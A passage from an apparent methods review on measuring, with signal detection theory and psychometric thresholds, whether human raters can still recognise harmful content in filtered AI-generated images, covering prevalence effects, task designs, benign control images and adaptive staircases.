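The effect is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including forcing people to slow down and having two people search together. Only one raised detection of rare targets: inserting short bursts of trials in which targets were common and people received feedback. False alarms rose too, as we'd expect if the bursts had mainly moved the criterion back.

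### People also widen their idea of a threat

A second body of evidence suggests the opposite. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% over the first 200 trials to 6% from trial 351 onwards. By the end, these students were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students for whom the share stayed at 50% hardly changed their judgments.

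The effect persisted through several attempts to remove it. It still appeared when the researchers told participants that blue dots would become less common, when the drop was sudden, and when they asked participants to judge consistently. Also offering $10 to the five most consistent participants made the effect somewhat smaller but didn't eliminate it. When blue dots became more common instead, participants counted a narrower range of colors as blue.

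Two of the experiments come closer to content moderation. In one, 48 students judged whether computer-generated faces were a threat. When threatening faces became rare, the students began to call more of the neutral faces threatening. In the other, 84 students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected short research proposals. When the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, the students began rejecting ambiguous proposals of a kind they had earlier approved.

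Levari and colleagues did not calculate d′ or c, because they thought there was no objectively correct answer to whether a dot is blue or a proposal is unethical. The pattern still amounts to a more liberal criterion. If a filter had removed nearly all nudity, raters could begin flagging swimwear, and the recognition percentage would then understate how well the filter worked.

### What may reconcile the two

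Feedback explains much of the difference. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) repeated the dot task online and got usable data from 51 participants, each of whom did it once with feedback after every answer and once without. After 200 trials, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10%. People then became less willing to call a dot blue when they got feedback, and more willing when they didn't. When the researchers split the colour range in half and treated the blue half as signal, d′ was largely unchanged with or without feedback.

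Their explanation is that raters can monitor both their answers and their errors. As targets become rare, a rater without feedback notices a long run of "no" answers, suspects they have become too strict, and loosens their criterion. A rater with feedback sees that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and tightens their criterion. In a second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes instead of colours, the loosening appeared only in people who did the no-feedback condition first. Those who had just had feedback kept the strict criterion they had learned.

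Later work mostly agrees about feedback, though the liberal shift without it is less reliable than the conservative shift with it. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), a conference abstract, reports a search for a letter T among Ls, with the target present on 80% or 20% of trials. With feedback, 106 participants missed more targets when they were rare. Without it, 98 participants made more false alarms when targets were rare but did not miss more of them. In the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, feedback after every trial enlarged the conservative shift by nearly one standard deviation. Summaries given after each block made no detectable difference, but those results all came from a single publication.

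Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked novices and experts to decide whether white blood cells were blast cells, which can be a sign of leukaemia. With feedback, novices became much more conservative when the share of blast cells fell from 50% to 20%. Novices who did the feedback condition first showed no significant change in the later condition without feedback. They had carried over a strict criterion, so c was already 0.89 at the start, when half of the cells were blasts, and it was 0.91 at the end. Experts showed the same overall pattern, with a smaller effect of rarity.

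What raters know about the base rate can also affect their response bias. Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback and still found more misses when targets were rare, but they told people before each set whether targets would be common or rare. Lyu and colleagues cite other studies in which information about the base rate made people conservative even without feedback. Such information doesn't always have this effect, though. Levari and colleagues warned some participants that blue dots would become rarer, and those participants still widened their idea of blue. Perhaps knowing that something will become rarer is less useful than knowing how rare it will be.

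The kind of judgement may account for the rest. Most people agree on whether a letter is a T, but "blue" and "unethical" have no clear boundary, which leaves people more room to shift where they draw the line. The evidence for this is less consistent. Face matching falls somewhere in between, and of three studies that tested it without feedback, one found a liberal shift, one found a small liberal shift and one found none. Cox's letter search also produced extra false alarms, which shows that people can loosen their criterion even when the target is clear-cut.

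None of these experiments used filtered images, so applying their results to filter studies takes some guesswork. Raters in filter studies seldom get feedback after each answer. For a loosely bounded category such as "sexualised content", Levari's experiments are probably the nearest match, which suggests that rarity would inflate the recognition percentage. For a named cartoon character, rarity would more likely deflate it, especially if the raters know that most images are clean. A researcher therefore can't correct a recognition percentage for bias by assuming that the error is always in the same direction.

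### Games that teach people to spot fake news

Misinformation research has already faced this problem. "Inoculation" games expose players to weakened doses of manipulation so that they will recognise it later. In *Bad News*, for example, the player plays someone who spreads fake news. Researchers had people rate headlines before and after playing, found that players gave fake headlines worse ratings afterwards, and concluded that the games worked.

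Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified inoculation interventions do not improve discrimination between true and fake news*, reanalysed five of these studies, which covered *Bad News* and a similar game called *Go Viral!*. They plotted ROC curves from the ratings of true and fake items. Where the two kinds of item were comparable, the games did not make players better at telling them apart. Players became more likely to call any news false, including the true items. If most of the news a person sees is true, this shift could easily do more harm than good.

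The games' defenders replied with new data. Leder and colleagues (2024), whose team included developers of the games, reported in *Feedback exercises boost discernment of misinformation for gamified inoculation interventions* that players did get better at telling true from fake when the game included practice with feedback. Simchon and colleagues (2025) applied signal detection theory to 33 inoculation experiments and found better discrimination on average, without a general shift towards distrust. The reanalysis therefore seems correct that the original studies reported bias as skill, but it doesn't show that inoculation fails in general. Both sides now argue about discrimination and bias, which is more useful than arguing about average ratings of fake headlines.

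### Police line-ups

A witness to a crime can view the faces in a line-up all at once (a simultaneous line-up) or one at a time (a sequential line-up). For years, many psychologists recommended sequential line-ups, which tend to reduce identifications of innocent suspects proportionally more than identifications of guilty ones. This raises the ratio of correct to false identifications.

This ratio also rises when witnesses become more cautious. For a yes-or-no judgement with a d′ of 1.5, moving c from 0 to 1 changes the hit rate from 77% to 40% and the false-alarm rate from 23% to 4%. The ratio triples, from about 3.4 to 10, though the witness's memory is no better. In *Receiver operating characteristic analysis of eyewitness memory*, Mickes, Flowe and Wixted (2012) instead used witnesses' confidence to plot ROC curves for both procedures. The simultaneous line-up did as well as the sequential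 one or better, which suggested that the sequential procedure had mostly made witnesses more reluctant to choose.

Critics, notably Gary Wells and colleagues, object that a line-up isn't a yes-or-no task. Besides the suspect, it contains fillers, people whom the police know to be innocent, and the ROC curves count only choices of the suspect. If a procedure leads uncertain witnesses to pick a filler rather than an innocent suspect, its curve improves even though nobody remembers the culprit any better. Wixted and Mickes accept that the curve doesn't directly measure memory, but argue that police need to know which procedure best separates guilty suspects from innocent ones, whatever the psychological reason. In 2014, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences judged ROC analysis an improvement on the ratio, but wanted researchers to explore other methods too and did not endorse either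 kind of line-up.

The ROC analysis removed the main argument for sequential line-ups, and the objections to it are mostly about what the curves mean psychologically. Filter studies face a similar choice about what to measure when raters have to name what they see, since a rater can notice that something is there and still name the wrong character.

### Two reading aids that raised F1

In *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias*, Hinterreiter, Bahß and colleagues (2026) tested whether visual aids could teach people to notice slanted wording in the news. The 214 participants read nine short statements, either with one of six aids or with none. They then read six new statements without an aid and clicked on the words they thought were biased. One aid highlighted biased words. Another was a gauge that showed how much of the statement was biased and labelled the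 amount low, medium or high.

Hinterreiter and colleagues scored the clicks against experts' labels using F1 and d′. F1, a standard measure in computer science, combines recall, the share of biased words a person finds, with precision, the share of their clicks that are right.

| | Mean F1 | Mean d′ | Adjusted gain in d′ over no aid (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 0.427 | 0.957 | |
| Gauge | 0.526 | 1.203 | 0.14 (−0.07 to 0.34) |
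| Highlights | 0.510 | 1.276 | 0.25 (0.05 to 0.46) |

Both aids raised F1 by a statistically significant amount, but only the highlights significantly raised d′. Judged by F1 alone, the gauge would have looked at least as good as the highlights. Participants without an aid had found only a quarter of the biased words, so marking more words was an easy way to improve F1. Hinterreiter and colleagues suggest that the gauge taught people roughly how much to mark, while the highlights taught them what biased wording looks like.

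The contrast is weaker than it sounds because the two intervals overlap heavily, and one effect can reach significance while another misses it even if the effects don't differ. The researchers did not test the two aids against each other or report c. We can roughly estimate the change in c from precision and recall if we assume that between a tenth and a fifth of the words were biased, as in the full set of statements. Compared with no aid, c fell by nearly 0.3 with the gauge and nearly 0.2 with the highlights, while d′ rose by about 0.2 with the gauge and 0.3 with the highlights. On this estimate, both aids made people more willing to mark words and somewhat better at choosing them, but in different proportions.

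## What should raters be asked, and about which images?

Researchers can limit response bias by choosing a task in which a rater's readiness to say yes matters less. No task removes bias completely, and even a good one gives a misleading score if the images are badly chosen.

### The tasks and their scores

The table below shows how a rater with a d′ of 1 would score on common tasks under the basic model. It assumes equal numbers of each kind of trial and no bias.

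| Task | What the rater does | Correct | Correct by guessing | Main bias that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Says whether one image contains the content | 69% | 50% | Readiness to say yes |
| Yes/no with confidence | Also says how sure they are | 69% | 50% | Personal use of the scale |
| 2AFC | Picks which of two images has the harmful source | 76% | 50% | Preference for a side |
| Same–different | Says whether two images are of the same kind | 56% | 50% | Readiness to say "different" |
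| Odd one out | Picks the one of three that differs | 42% | 33% | Preference for a position |
| Category choice | Picks a kind of content from a list | Varies | Varies | Preference for some categories |
| Free naming | Types what they see | Varies | Near 0% | Readiness to offer a name |

The same person could therefore get anything from 42% to 76% right without seeing any more or less, so percentages from different tasks aren't comparable. Nichols, Rathgeb and colleagues (2022), in *Psychophysical Evaluation of Human Performance in Detecting Digital Face Image Manipulations*, offer a real example. They analysed answers from 227 people who looked for faces that software had swapped, morphed or retouched. In a 2AFC task, participants saw a manipulated face beside an authentic one and picked the manipulated one correctly 75.43% of the time. In a task called ABX, they saw a labelled example of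 each kind, one after the other, and then classified a third face. They got only 62.92% of those right, yet the average d′ was almost the same, at 1.07 for 2AFC and 1.02 for ABX. The ABX figure comes from solving this equation for d′, where P is the share an unbiased rater would get right:

P = Φ(d′/√2) × Φ(d′/√6) + Φ(−d′/√2) × Φ(−d′/√6)

The two tasks differed in viewing time and in the images they used, so the close match may be partly luck.

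The yes/no task is the easiest to run and the closest to a user's experience, since users normally see one output at a time. Its score is d′ = z(H) − z(F). Nichols and colleagues recommend a random order with equal numbers of signal and noise trials, and they stress that raters should know about the equal split. With confidence ratings, the researcher can calculate d_a or A_z instead. Raters differ in how often they choose "certain", so it's best to fit a separate curve for each rater if there are enough answers. In the face study, participants were more often right when they were more confident, although on ABX trials, answers in the lower half of the confidence scale were little better than guesses.

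In a 2AFC task, the rater doesn't need a cut-off for saying yes, because one of the two images always has a harmful source. Someone too cautious ever to report a blurred gun may still pick the right picture most of the time. If raters don't favour a side, d′ is √2 × z(share correct). If they might, H becomes the share of "left" answers when the harmful source is on the left, F becomes the share of "left" answers when it is on the right, and

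d′ = [z(H) − z(F)] / √2

*The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* uses the term "position bias" for a preference for one side, and distinguishes it from the criterion bias of tasks with a single image. Suppose a rater with a d′ of 1 favours the left, and is right 89% of the time when the harmful source is on the left but only 58% when it is on the right. The average is about 73%, slightly below the unbiased 76%, and the formula still gives a d′ of 1. The researcher should put the harmful source on each side equally often, because otherwise the rater's preference would raise or lower the score. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* notes that observers can likewise favour the first or second of two items shown in succession. Images from earlier trials can also influence a choice, according to *Contradictory Behavioral Biases Result from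 the Influence of Past Stimuli on Perception*.

The larger drawback of 2AFC is that users don't get a matched harmless image to compare an output with. The task measures how well people can tell the two apart under favourable conditions, so it is a good check when almost everyone answers no to single images.

Same–different and odd-one-out tasks have the advantage that the researcher doesn't have to tell raters what kind of harm to look for. For same–different, the simplest model says that a rater answers "different" when the evidence from the two images differs by more than some amount k. If F is the share of same pairs that raters call different, then F = 2Φ(−k/√2), which gives k. With H as the share of different pairs that raters call different, d′ is the value that satisfies

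H = Φ((d′ − k)/√2) + Φ((−d′ − k)/√2)

Odd-one-out scores convert to d′ through a similar model, usually with a published table. Both tasks have a serious weakness here because raters respond to any difference between images, such as a redder sky. The images in a trial therefore have to match in everything except the content of interest, which is hard to achieve with generated pictures. Scores are also close to chance unless d′ is large, so these tasks need many trials.

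*A Design Space of Vision Science Methods for Visualization Research* (2020) describes choice among several alternatives as a standard response type in vision research. With filtered images, the list needs a "none of these" option, or raters will report harm in every picture. The answers give a separate d′ for each category. For weapons, H is the share of weapon trials on which raters chose "weapon", and F is the same share for matched benign trials. An image with both a weapon and a naked person doesn't fit a single choice, so a separate yes/no question for each category, as in the *REVISION* study, is often better.

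Free naming gives raters the fewest hints. To calculate d′, the researcher decides in advance which names to accept, then compares how often raters answer "Iron Man" when the source showed Iron Man with how often they do so when it showed another robot.

### Noticing that something is there and knowing what it is

When an image is degraded, people can detect an object without being able to identify it. *Object Localization Does Not Imply Awareness of Object Category* describes an experiment in which people saw briefly flashed pictures. They were as accurate at saying whether an object was a face, a house or a car as at saying whether there was an object at all, but they needed a longer look to identify a particular actor or make of car. In another experiment, with degraded objects, people were worse at naming the category than at detecting the object. *The Time-Course of Visual Categorizations*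 similarly reports that people spot an animal faster than they spot a bird.

If filtered images behave like those degraded objects, asking raters only for names will understate what they can still detect. Singh and colleagues found a similar gap when they used an AI grader to check 100 images of copyrighted characters. After filtering, the grader's average score for the presence of a recognisable type of character had fallen from 1.00 to 0.15, and its score for the specific character to 0.02. For Spider-Man, the two scores after filtering were 0.50 and 0.10.

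For copyright, it matters most whether raters can identify the character, while for weapons it matters most whether they can see one at all, so a study that covers both needs both questions. Raters can answer both about the same image, as long as the detection question comes first. A question that mentions Iron Man tells them what to look for, and they may then see him in any red robot. After the main task, raters can look at unfiltered pictures of the people and characters and say which ones they know. Without this check, failing to name an obscure politician could count as a success for the filter even if the rater wouldn't have recognized the politician in the unfiltered image.

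### What an Unsure button does to the estimate

Unsure answers can distort the estimate of d′ if a researcher counts them the wrong way. In the basic model, Unsure covers the middle of the evidence scale, between a cut-off for yes and a lower one for no. For example, a rater with a d′ of 1 might say yes to 50% of signal trials and 16% of noise trials, and Unsure to 34% of each. Counting every Unsure as a no, or every one as a yes, still gives a d′ of about 1, but dropping the Unsure trials raises the estimate to about 1.4.

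| How the researcher counts Unsure | H | F | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| As no | 50% | 16% | 1.00 |
| As yes | 84% | 50% | 1.00 |
| Half as yes, half as no | 67% | 33% | 0.88 |
| Leaves it out | 76% | 24% | 1.41 |

Counting every Unsure answer as no, or every one as yes, moves the criterion but leaves d′ unchanged. Leaving these answers out raises d′ by 41%, because it discards the hardest trials. Splitting them evenly between yes and no lowers d′, because it treats each one as a random guess even though the evidence in that range still slightly favours one answer.

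Singh and colleagues counted Unsure responses as no, which lowers the recognition percentage. If they had also measured false alarms and applied the same rule to them, the rule would have distorted d′ little.

Ties in a 2AFC task raise the same problem. In *TRIG* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), 24 people made 4,800 comparisons between images, choosing the one with the more realistic texture or pressing a Tie button. In 102 comparisons between two image generators, participants preferred the first 42 times and the second 16 times, and called 44 ties. The first generator wins 72% of the comparisons if we leave out the ties and 63% if we split them, as Xu and colleagues did. These preferences had no right answer, but if choosing the first generator had counted as correctly identifying a harmful source, d′ would be 0.84 without the ties and 0.46 with them split.

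There are still reasons to let raters say that they don't know. *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021) included a "not sure" button because earlier work had found that this option reduced stress and fatigue. *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* (García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, 2017) gives a more basic reason, which is that undecided observers who have to guess may favour one answer, and the data then mix what they perceived with how they guess. The paper proposes a third response for indecision and a model that uses it.

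Their model of guessing is disputed. *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* compared it with a standard signal detection model on 19 groups of data that showed a decisional bias. The standard model fitted better than the indecision model in all but one group, and better than a simpler version of it in all 19. This suggests people often have a leaning even when they feel undecided, though it doesn't show that an Unsure button is useless.

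A confidence scale whose lowest level is "just guessing" seems the best compromise. Raters can admit that they don't know, and the researcher still learns which way they lean. If a study uses an Unsure button, it should report the number of Unsure answers separately for signal and noise trials.

### Choosing the benign images

The choice of noise trials can change d′ as much as the filter does. If the signal trials are edited pictures of Iron Man and the noise trials are pictures of violins, d′ will be high no matter how well the filter worked, because raters only have to tell robots from violins.

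A better comparison is a benign source that resembles the harmful one in everything except the harm. A street scene with a gun should be paired with one from the same generator that has an umbrella in the same place, a similar person and a similar background. A nude figure should be paired with a clothed one, and a famous politician with an unknown one in a suit. Singh and colleagues' test set already includes some of what these pairs require, such as 15 benign objects, 13 backgrounds and specified positions for each object. But in half of its multi-object pictures, the benign object appears beside the harmful one, so those pictures can't serve as noise trials.

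The benign images also need a sham edit, which is the same kind of edit applied to harmless content. If only the images from harmful sources are edited, raters can learn that smudged hands or odd shadows mean "harmful". The people described earlier who judged AI-edited photographs told them from untouched ones with a d′ of about 0.92. If a filter's traces were equally visible, raters comparing edited images from harmful sources with unedited benign ones could score 74% in a 2AFC task, even if the filter had removed the gun completely.

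For some filters, a sham edit is easy to make. A researcher can blur the same region of a benign photo, or run a harmless reply through the same rewriting system. For concept erasure, the researcher can use the treated model to generate images from benign prompts.

A filter that edits only what it detects is harder to work with because it returns benign pictures unchanged. With the *REVISION* filter, a researcher could intervene before or after detection. The detector follows a written policy and, for each forbidden item, gives the editing model the bounding box, the replacement, a description of the item, and a few words that mark what should change.

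- **Change the policy.** The researcher adds umbrellas to the forbidden list for the sham images only. The filter then finds the umbrella, draws its own box and replaces the umbrella just as it would replace a gun.
- **Supply the outputs by hand.** The researcher skips detection and gives the editing model a box around the umbrella, along with the descriptions and marking words. This gives more control over the size and position of the edit, but a box drawn by hand may be neater than one from the model.

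In either case, the filter's edit and the sham edit should produce the same kind of result. If the filter turns guns into phones, the sham edit should turn umbrellas into phones. Raters then compare two edited pictures of people with phones, and if they can still tell which phone was a gun, that is evidence of a leak. Singh and colleagues did not make sham edits, but their design allows for them, since an operator can rewrite the policy and choose other replacements.

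Unedited benign images are still worth including because comparing them with unedited harmful images gives a d′ for content before filtering. Comparing them with the sham edits also shows how visible the editing is. The main comparison, though, is between the filtered harmful images and the sham edits.

When a filter depends on detection, the signal trials in a study of the whole system should include undetected images, reported separately from failed edits. In the *REVISION* study, the detector flagged the right category in 88.4% of the 800 images, and *REVISION* describes its human results as covering content that the filter had detected. If every image the detector missed contained its intended content, and people recognised that content as often as they did in the originals, recognition across everything the system delivered would be about 25% instead of 15.40%. This estimate is probably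 too high, because some of the missed images contained nothing to detect.

### Checking what the sources contain

A prompt is poor evidence of what an image contains. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) had eight annotators rate 1,500 images from five generators on a four-point scale, with at least four people rating each image. Annotators judged 47.6% of the 250 images from sexual prompts to contain problematic sexual content. They rated 9.2% of the 250 as mild, 32.4% as moderate and 6.0% as extreme, so the problematic share drops to 38.4% if mild content counts as safe. They found sexual content in 0.8% of images from ordinary news captions.

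The share also varied by generator, from 32% to 66%, and by type of harm. Prompts for gore produced problematic violence in 89.2% of images.

If a study treats every image from a sexual prompt as a signal trial, the images without nudity lower d′. Suppose 47.6% of these trials contain nudity, and raters falsely report it in 5% of images without any. Before filtering, they recognise it in 90% of the images that do contain it, which gives a d′ of 2.93. Across all the signal trials, however, H is only 45% and d′ appears to be 1.53. After a filter cuts recognition to 20% for the images that originally contained nudity, the true d′ is 0.80 but the calculated one is 0.48. The study would therefore overstate how thorough the filter is and understate how harmful the unfiltered images are.

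Images used as noise trials can also contain the harm that raters are asked to detect. In the same study, 7.6% of images from gore prompts contained sexual content, and 16.8% of images from sexual prompts contained violence. If researchers use images from one harmful category as noise trials for another, they will therefore count some correct answers as false alarms.

The remedy is to have people record what is actually visible in every source image before filtering. They shouldn't also rate the filtered versions, because they might remember the originals. Annotators in Giakoumoglou and colleagues' study agreed closely about sexual content, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. For hate speech and stereotypes, kappa was only 0.61 and 0.62, so those sources need more checkers, or a separate group for disputed images. Leaving out disputed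 images makes the scores easier to interpret, but it also removes borderline content that the filter will meet in use, so the researcher should report how many were disputed.

Singh and colleagues list this kind of check as future work. They point out that small objects such as cigarettes are especially likely to be missing from a generated picture, in which case neither a detector nor a rater can find them.

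### What raters know before they look

Raters who know what to look for may find much more than those who don't. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged*, tested this with CamHarmTI, a set of social media posts whose pictures contain hidden words that make the posts harmful when read with the accompanying text. In one part of the study, 114 people who hadn't been told about the hidden words judged whether posts were harmful. The study used six posts, two for each of three ways of hiding a word. People were correct between 64.39% and 89.29% of the time, depending on how the word was hidden and whether they used a phone or a desktop computer.

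In the other part, four people knew there were words to find. Each inspected 300 posts, and on average they read 95.75% to 98.25% of the words, depending on the type.

The gap is consistent with the idea that instructions matter, but it doesn't show how much. The first group judged harm and the second read words, so someone in the first group could have read a word without finding the post harmful, or disliked a post without noticing the word. The groups also saw different numbers of posts, and the second had only four members. Only 17 people in the first group used desktop computers, so the desktop percentages are especially rough. All six posts were harmful, so the first group's scores are hit rates without false-alarm rates.

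Nichols and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with wording. One study asked people which faces had been digitally manipulated, and a later one asked which were morphs, or blends of two faces. People did worse in the later study, but its morphs were also harder to spot.

A researcher can isolate the effect of instructions by randomly assigning raters to be told or not told what to look for, then showing both groups the same filtered images and sham edits. The uninformed group represents users who come across an output by chance, and the informed group represents people searching it for what the filter removed. Testing the same raters under both conditions requires fewer people, but the uninformed round has to come first, so raters have had practice by the time they start the informed round.

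## How strong must a filter be before content becomes unrecognisable?

Recognition fades gradually as a filter gets stronger, so the answer depends on how much recognition is acceptable. The psychometric function is a curve that relates filter strength to raters' performance, and a threshold is the strength at which performance falls to a stated level. Similarly, a person reading an eye chart reads the large letters easily, gets some of the smaller ones right, and can only guess at the smallest.

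### The curve and its parameters

The usual formula is

ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) F(x; α, β)

Here ψ(x) is the probability of a correct answer (or a yes) when the filter has strength x. The other symbols are:

- x, the strength of the filter. For a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, x is usually the standard deviation σ of the weights, in pixels.
- F, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, which has nothing to do with the false-alarm rate F. Textbooks draw it rising, because a stronger stimulus is easier to see. For a filter it falls, from 1 when the content is plain to 0 when nothing is left.
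- α, the location of the curve. In the version below, it is the strength at which F equals one half.
- β, the slope, or how abruptly performance drops around α.
- γ, the guess rate, which is how raters perform when they can see nothing. It is 0.5 in a 2AFC task and equals the false-alarm rate in a yes/no task.
- λ, the lapse rate, which is the share of errors raters make even on the easiest images, because they sneeze or press the wrong key.

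Suppose ten raters do a 2AFC task with matched pairs of blurred street scenes. In each pair, one scene originally contained a gun. Each rater judges ten pairs at each of five levels of blur, giving 100 answers per level. For F we can use 1 / [1 + (x/α)^β], because we can fit it by hand. We also assume a lapse rate of 0.02.

| Blur σ (pixels) | Correct out of 100 | F | ln[F / (1 − F)] | Fitted curve |
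|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96 | 0.96 | 3.14 | 96% |
| 4 | 87 | 0.77 | 1.21 | 89% |
| 8 | 75 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 74% |
| 16 | 58 | 0.17 | −1.61 | 59% |
| 32 | 53 | 0.06 | −2.71 | 53% |

The third column is the share correct minus the guess rate of 0.5, all divided by 0.48, which is 1 − γ − λ. The fourth column should fall by the same amount each time the blur doubles. The best-fitting straight line drops by 1.45 per doubling and crosses zero at a blur of 8.1 pixels, so α is 8.1. Dividing 1.45 by ln 2 gives a β of 2.1.

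Software would instead search for the parameters that make the raters' answers most probable. This is better because it gives less weight to the top and bottom rows, where one or two answers can shift the fourth column a lot. The lapse rate also matters a little, since setting λ to zero lowers the blur at which raters are 75% correct from 7.8 pixels to 7.3. *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds* (Chopin, Szinte and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that a small fixed lapse rate causes no bias if it is within about one percentage point of the true rate.

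### The threshold depends on the level and the question

The same fitted curve gives very different thresholds for different levels of performance.

| Share correct in 2AFC | Blur σ (pixels) |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3.8 |
| 75% | 7.8 |
| 60% | 15 |
| 55% | 23 |
| 51% | 51 |

Vision researchers often choose 75% because it is halfway between guessing and perfection. That convention is sensible for comparing people's eyesight but is a poor definition of "unrecognisable", since raters at this threshold still pick out the gun three times in four. A company that wants to hide the gun needs a level much nearer 50%. The curve never quite reaches 50%, though, and its lower end depends heavily on the formula chosen for F. The figure of 51 pixels is an extrapolation, because nobody in the example saw a blur above 32 pixels. It's better to collect data around the filter strength the company means to use.

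The measured threshold also depends on the question put to raters. Suppose a researcher shows one image at a time and defines the threshold as the blur at which raters say yes to half of the signal trials. Take two raters who see equally well and whose false-alarm rates do not change with blur. The first says yes to 2% of benign images. Under the basic signal detection model, this rater reaches the threshold when d′ is 2.05, which on the fitted curve happens at 3.5 pixels. The second says yes to 20% of benign images and reaches the threshold when d′ is 0.84, at 8.9 pixels. A rater who says yes to half of the benign images would never drop below 50% on signal trials, however strong the blur.

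In a 2AFC task, these people would all get about the same threshold, apart from any effect of preferring one side. A company that relied on the cautious rater would choose a blur of 3.5 pixels, but people comparing pairs still find the gun about 91% of the time at that blur.

### Where to place the trials

The invented study used fixed levels, which the researcher chooses beforehand and shows in random order. Psychologists call this the method of constant stimuli. Levitt (1971), in *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics*, gives the rule of thumb that the levels should produce from roughly 10% to 90% positive responses. Finding that range often takes a pilot study. Fixed levels let the researcher measure the whole curve and see whether its assumed shape is wrong, but they require a lot of trials, many of them far from the threshold.

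A staircase changes the filter after each answer. In the simplest version, the blur gets one step heavier after a correct answer and one step lighter after an error, so it settles at 50% correct, which is chance in a 2AFC task. Levitt describes rules that make the task harder only after several correct answers in a row. If two are required, the staircase settles where the probability of a correct answer, p, satisfies p² = 0.5, which gives 70.7%. Requiring three gives 79.4%, and requiring four gives 84.1%. On the fitted curve, the threshold would be 9.2 pixels under the two-answer rule and 6.5 under the three-answer rule, so researchers have to report which rule they used.

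None of these rules finds the 75% point, but Kaernbach (1991) does so in *Simple adaptive testing with the weighted up-down method* by using steps of unequal size. The staircase balances when the probability of a correct answer times the step towards harder equals the probability of an error times the step towards easier. To target 75%, the blur therefore gets one step heavier after each correct answer and three steps lighter after each error. In simulations, this method reached the same precision as the two-answer rule in about 10% less time. On a mailing list, Kaernbach later described a variant that accepts "I don't know" as an answer, which he says made the procedure more efficient and more comfortable without harming its validity.

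Bayesian methods use all the answers so far. They start with a range of possible thresholds, give each one a probability, and update the probabilities after every answer. QUEST, a widely used example, places the next trial where the threshold most probably lies. Methods like this often assume a value for the slope because, according to *Efficient estimation of stereo thresholds*, estimating it for each person needs far more trials.

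Dolhasz, Harvey and Williams (2019), in *Learning to Observe*, used QUEST on edited photographs. They brightened or darkened one object in each of 300 pictures and asked people to pick the original from a pair. A mask marked the object, so nobody had to search for it. Each of the 120 observers saw 15 pictures and judged at least 20 versions of each. They fitted a curve for every combination of observer and picture, took the 75% point of each curve as the threshold, and averaged the thresholds across observers. These thresholds measure whether people notice an edit, not whether they recognise what it hides, but the same design would work for recognition.

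The psi method chooses the trial whose answer should most reduce uncertainty about the threshold and the slope. A later version, psi-marginal, can target uncertainty about the threshold alone. Chopin and colleagues compared these and other methods in simulated 2AFC tasks of 60, 90 and 120 trials. With fixed levels, the middle half of the estimates spanned more than 50% of the true threshold. That span was below 35% for the Bayesian methods, and about 15% for psi-marginal with 120 trials. Psi-marginal with 60 trials was about as precise as psi with 120. The comparison puts fixed levels at a disadvantage, because the researchers spread nine of them over a very wide range and gave each only 7 to 13 trials.

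People also respond less consistently than simulated observers. *A comparison of fixed-step-size and Bayesian staircases for sensory threshold estimation* (2007) found Bayesian staircases more efficient than fixed-step-size ones in simulation, but with people the two appeared equally efficient and neither settled on a stable value. It recommends 18 to 30 reversals (changes of direction) of a fixed-step-size staircase with the three-answer rule, well above the six or eight that Levitt gives as a minimum.

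Newer software handles several dimensions at once, such as the amount of blur, the size of the object and the lighting. The AEPsych platform does this with Gaussian processes, which estimate a smooth surface without fixing its formula in advance. *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation* (2022) used AEPsych in its human experiments to test ways of choosing trials near a threshold. However, *NEST* (2024) warns that the accuracy of such flexible methods depends a good deal on difficult modelling choices.

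When only one filter setting varies, the older methods still work well. *ALINE* (2025) trains a neural network to choose trials, and it estimated thresholds and slopes about as well as psi-marginal and QUEST+, an extension of QUEST that estimates all the parameters. *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (November 2026) still uses psi-marginal as a baseline.

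The table gives roughly how many trials are needed to measure one threshold for one rater. The figures for fixed levels and AEPsych are planning guesses, because the right number depends on the precision needed.

| Method | What it estimates | Rough number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed levels | The whole curve | 200–500 |
| Staircase | One point on the curve | 18–30 reversals, often about 100 trials |
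| QUEST | Threshold, with an assumed slope | 20–60 |
| Psi and psi-marginal | Threshold, allowing for an unknown slope | 60–120 |
| AEPsych | A surface over several dimensions | Hundreds, more with each dimension |

Recognition thresholds are harder to measure for filtered images than for tones or flashes of light, because a rater who has seen a gun under a light blur will probably recognise it under a heavy one. Each trial therefore needs a new picture, or the researcher has to start with the heaviest blur. New pictures solve the memory problem, but some are easier to recognise than others at the same level of blur.

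Averaging over pictures can be badly misleading. Suppose half of the pictures have an α of 4 pixels and the other half an α of 16, with a β of 4 and no lapses for both. The pooled 2AFC score is then exactly 75% at a blur of 8 pixels, but raters are right 53% of the time for the first half and 97% for the second. A filter set to that blur would leave half of the guns easy to recognise, so a study should report thresholds for individual pictures, or at least for the ones that are hardest to hide.

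### A blur study with content moderators

Unlike people testing a filter, content moderators want an image blurred enough to be less upsetting but still clear enough to classify. Dang, Riedl and Lease (2018), in *But Who Protects the Moderators?*, asked how little of an objectionable image a reviewer could see and still identify it correctly.

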